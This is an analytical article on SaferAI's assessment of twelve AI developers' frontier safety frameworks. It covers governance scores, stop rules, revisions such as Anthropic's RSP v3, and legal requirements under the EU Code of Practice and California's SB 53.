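SaferAI, Concordia AI and the Frontier Model Forum cannot compel a developer to name a risk owner or warn its directors before a launch. A developer takes on these duties when it writes them into its own safety policy or a law imposes them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by SaferAI researchers in December 2025 and revised in 2026, scores the safety policies of the twelve companies on METR's list against SaferAI's framework.

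METR checked whether the twelve companies' policies mention a subject at all, and found accountability measures in every one. Stelling and colleagues instead graded how much each company had committed to do, and the median score for risk governance was 20%.

The twelve companies in the study all kept a promise to publish their policies. Six others agreed to do so at the Seoul summit in 2024 but had not by the time of the study. One of the six was Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, which later helped to write the companion to the Shanghai framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek never made the promise. The study therefore covers no Chinese company, and a median for all developers of advanced models would be lower than 20%.

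### How the scoring works

Stelling and colleagues turned SaferAI's framework into 65 criteria and scored all twelve policies on each one. Each criterion has a short checklist. For internal audit, for example, they looked for a unit that provides independent assurance and has the power to review both risks and controls.

A policy scores 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% for a passing reference, 25% for partial treatment, and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. It scores 75% for substantial detail, 90% for comprehensive detail, and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "may consider".

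Microsoft's 50% score for internal audit is typical. The company says its policy is subject to its wider governance procedures, "including independent internal audit". Stelling and colleagues gave this score because it is unclear whether the auditors would review how well Microsoft manages AI risks or only check that staff followed the procedures.

One researcher scored all the governance criteria, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency. They published a quotation and a reason for each score, so a company can dispute a particular judgement.

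Risk governance makes up a quarter of the overall score and 20 of the 65 criteria. These 20 criteria fall into the six governance categories of SaferAI's framework. The table shows each category's weight and how the categories add up to Anthropic's 49%, the highest governance score.

| Category | Weight | Criteria | Anthropic's score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | Risk owners; management risk committee; rules for proceeding; escalation | 44% | 10.9 |
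| Advice and challenge | 20% | Executive risk officer; advisory committee; risk tracking; people who can challenge management; risk reporting; central risk function | 39% | 7.8 |
| Audit | 20% | Internal audit; external audit | 50% | 10.0 |
| Oversight | 20% | Board committee; governing body outside the board | 50% | 10.0 |
| Culture | 10% | Tone from the top; risk culture; speaking up | 63% | 6.3 |
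| Transparency | 5% | Public reporting on risks; public reporting on governance; sharing information with industry and government | 72% | 3.6 |

Criteria in the same category count equally, so each counts for less when the category has more of them. An executive risk officer counts for 3.3% of the governance score and a governing body outside the board counts for 10%, although Campos and colleagues write that there "should be" a risk officer and mention outside bodies only as an example. Anthropic gains 7.5 points on the outside-body criterion because of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Without those points, its governance score would be about 41%, still ahead of G42 (38%) and OpenAI (35%).

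### Clear authority and little challenge

The governance scores range from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 75%. The next table summarizes the scores for twelve of the elements, with medians and counts of zeros calculated from the individual scores.

| Element | Median | Companies at 0% | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for proceeding or stopping | 63% | 0 | Six companies, 75% |
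| Escalation in an incident | 25% | 4 | NVIDIA, 75% |
| Risk reports to managers and the board | 25% | 2 | Anthropic and OpenAI, 75% |
| Named risk owners | 10% | 4 | Microsoft, 75% |
| People who can challenge management | 10% | 5 | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% |
| External audit | 10% | 1 | G42, 90% |
| Protection for staff who speak up | 5% | 6 | Anthropic and G42, 90% |
| Management risk committee | 0% | 9 | G42, 90% |
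| Executive risk officer | 0% | 8 | Anthropic, 75% |
| Central risk function | 0% | 9 | NVIDIA, 50% |
| Internal audit | 0% | 7 | Microsoft, 50% |
| Board risk committee | 0% | 7 | OpenAI and Naver, 90% |

Ten of the twelve companies score 50% or more on rules for proceeding, while no other element in the table has more than four companies at that level. These rules often specify who makes the final decision, which SaferAI's framework leaves open. OpenAI writes that its leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". In the version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

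The elements at the bottom of the table would let somebody question those decisions. No company has an established central risk function. NVIDIA comes closest, with teams that have the authority to intervene, but it doesn't define their roles. A typical policy therefore gives senior executives clear authority over a release but assigns hardly anyone to challenge them.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could close the governance gap fairly easily. The best practices combined score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. The researchers take the lower score as a sign that good methods for analysing frontier risks may not exist yet. But risk officers and audit functions have long existed in other industries, so the governance gap may only reflect companies' failure to adopt them.

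That is plausible for the individual elements. The 75% is harder to interpret because it combines the arrangements of different companies, and a single company could not adopt all of them. For example, Naver gives the final decision to its board, while OpenAI gives it to its executives and lets the board overrule them.

Experience with ordinary corporate governance doesn't seem to be enough for a high score. Microsoft and Amazon have been large listed companies for decades, but they score 25% and 21%, well below Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind (12%), Meta (15%) and xAI (16%) fall below the median.

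### What the highest scorers wrote

Microsoft comes closest to SaferAI's idea of a risk owner. It delegates authority over risk to designated senior executives. This is firmer than SaferAI's own risk register, where any individual in the organisation can be the owner. But Microsoft scores 0% for people who can challenge management, and its policy doesn't identify anyone whose job is to object when those executives accept a risk.

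**G42**, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, is the only company with a management committee devoted to risk. The members of its Frontier AI Governance Board are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. Judging by their titles, none of them appears to be responsible for product sales. Despite its name, the committee is not part of the board of directors, and G42 scores 0% for board oversight. G42 also scores 0% for risk owners, so responsibility rests with the committee as a whole.

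SaferAI's scorers credited this committee twice, giving it 90% as a decision-making body and 50% as a body that plausibly challenges management. If the committee makes the decisions, it can't independently challenge them, so one of the scores is probably too high. The study discloses that SaferAI also helped write G42's policy.

At **OpenAI**, the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and the risk that remains after safeguards, then makes recommendations. The company's leadership decides, and can do so without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board may reverse those decisions "where necessary".

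None of the three frameworks gives a board that power. In the earlier example of a model whose filters stopped only 94% of attacks, a board with OpenAI's powers could have cancelled the launch on 15 June, but only if it had first heard about the failed target. OpenAI promises the committee only "visibility into processes". OpenAI also scores 0% for internal audit and for an executive risk officer.

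**Naver**, a South Korean internet company, goes further and has the board or its risk management committee make the final decision. This arrangement earns 9 of the company's 18 points for governance. However, Naver scores only 10% for reporting on risk, and its policy barely describes what information the directors must receive.

Anthropic has the only clearly dedicated risk executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer's duties include approving training and deployment decisions, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the role belongs to the first or second line of defense. Under SaferAI's criterion, the executive should run the risk management process and own no risks. An officer who approves a release has a stake in it, so the score of 75% on this criterion looks generous.

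Anthropic does better on two points that SaferAI's framework leaves open. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously to the officer, a commitment METR quotes from version 2.2, and Anthropic promised a way to pass reports about the officer's own conduct to the board of directors. Anthropic also sent the Long-Term Benefit Trust each deployment decision, with the supporting safeguards report, before going ahead. This is close to the notice before launch that none of the five documents requires, although Stelling and colleagues describe a right to receive the decision, not to block it.

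### Stop rules and risk tolerance

METR finds conditions for halting deployment in nine of the policies and conditions for halting development in eight. SaferAI's grades are again lower, and the highest score it gives for a commitment to stop when safeguards fall short is 50%, which only Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI receive.

The policies differ considerably in when they require a developer to stop developing or withdraw a model. OpenAI commits to halting development at its "Critical" capability level but doesn't address withdrawing a model that is already public. Meta stops only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so it might no longer have to stop if a rival released a similar model. xAI says it "may" temporarily shut down a system, which doesn't commit it to doing so.

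G42 scores 25%, but its policy usefully distinguishes security from safeguards against misuse. G42 must pause further development if it can't reach the required level of security, and restrict deployment if it can't reach the required safeguards against misuse. This makes clear whether a company with weak misuse safeguards must also stop training, which SaferAI's rule leaves open.

None of the twelve companies describes a process for setting its risk tolerance, and none states what probability of catastrophe it would accept. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's figures are more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither definition works as a limit without a probability, such as 1% per year, to compare a model's estimated risk against.

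### How much weight the scores can bear

SaferAI scored the companies against its own framework. Campos, Papadatos and Murray co-wrote both the framework and the assessment with others, and they call the benchmark aspirational, so a low score shows how far a company is from SaferAI's ideal. A reader who doubts that a company needs a central risk function, for instance, has reason to give less weight to the zeros for that element.

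Rankings also depend on what the scorers count. Meta scores 21% overall in SaferAI's study, just ahead of Google DeepMind at 20%, while the AI Lab Watch scorecard gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments. They read only the safety policies, not model cards or research papers, partly so that companies that publish more would not gain an advantage.

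This choice matters most for board oversight. Amazon, Meta, NVIDIA and Google DeepMind all score 0%, although each is, or belongs to, a listed company, which must have an audit committee. The score means that their safety policies don't give a board committee a role. It is still informative, because an audit committee that oversees the accounts may never discuss a model's release.

Written commitments also may not lead to action. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), a summary of an update to the International AI Safety Report, likewise describes the implementation of these policies as mixed. The scorers could not check whether a committee had ever met or whether an auditor was competent. A company far from the frontier can also easily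 promise a great deal, because its models may never trigger the promise. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in capability.

### Revisions since the scoring

Two companies weakened parts of their policies while the study was under way. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's policy named three councils that could take part in governance. In version 3.0 the company replaced the names with "appropriate governance function", and its score for an advisory committee fell. An auditor can ask whether a named council met before a release, but can't put that question about an unnamed function. (The study's summary of Google DeepMind still counts the three councils as a strength, presumably because nobody updated it.)

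Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. It lost points on external audit, escalation and information sharing. xAI did not clearly justify the changes, so outsiders could not tell whether it had learned something or just wanted more freedom.

Anthropic made the largest change. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, removed the commitments to pause unilaterally. Anthropic explained its reasons publicly and at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with unexplained changes by other developers.

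The new version relies on Risk Reports, external review of those reports, and a published roadmap for safety work. In April 2026, with version 3.2, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. The trust must also receive regular briefings. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

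In SaferAI's terms, Anthropic has weakened its stop rule and strengthened its outside challenge. The trust's approval of reviewers addresses a standard objection to external audit, that a company picks its own judges. Version 2.2 also promised a narrower review, which covered procedure but not the substance of the company's decisions. But a reviewer who finds a serious flaw now reports to a company that no longer promises to stop on its own. The 49% score applies to version 2.2, so it reflects neither change, and other companies may also have revised their policies since the scoring.

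SaferAI does not seem to have published newer scores. The nearest substitute is *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a US think tank. It grades whole companies in six areas, including governance and accountability, using public information and the companies' own answers. Anthropic leads in five areas. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, and no company got above a C+.

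The index confirms that Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead, but it can't be used to update the results for particular elements. Its nine companies, listed in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, include only five of SaferAI's twelve. It leaves out Microsoft, G42 and Naver, which had the best scores for risk owners, a risk committee and a deciding board.

### What the law now asks for

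Legislators have begun to require some of these elements. Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, also allocates responsibility for oversight, ownership, support and assurance in a way that closely matches a board and the three lines. It covers resources, a healthy risk culture and readiness for serious incidents too. The template is indirect evidence of what the code contains, and METR cautions that it may not fully comply with the code. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety policy and comply with it. The policy must describe the company's capability thresholds and its approach to incorporating national and international standards,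 a category that includes documents such as NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. With each new model, a developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

SB 53 also sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own policy, though Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer of them. A company can break a promise that its risk officer will sign every release, but it can hardly break a statement that it "may consider" the officer's advice. The policies that score best on SaferAI's scale therefore expose companies to the most liability.
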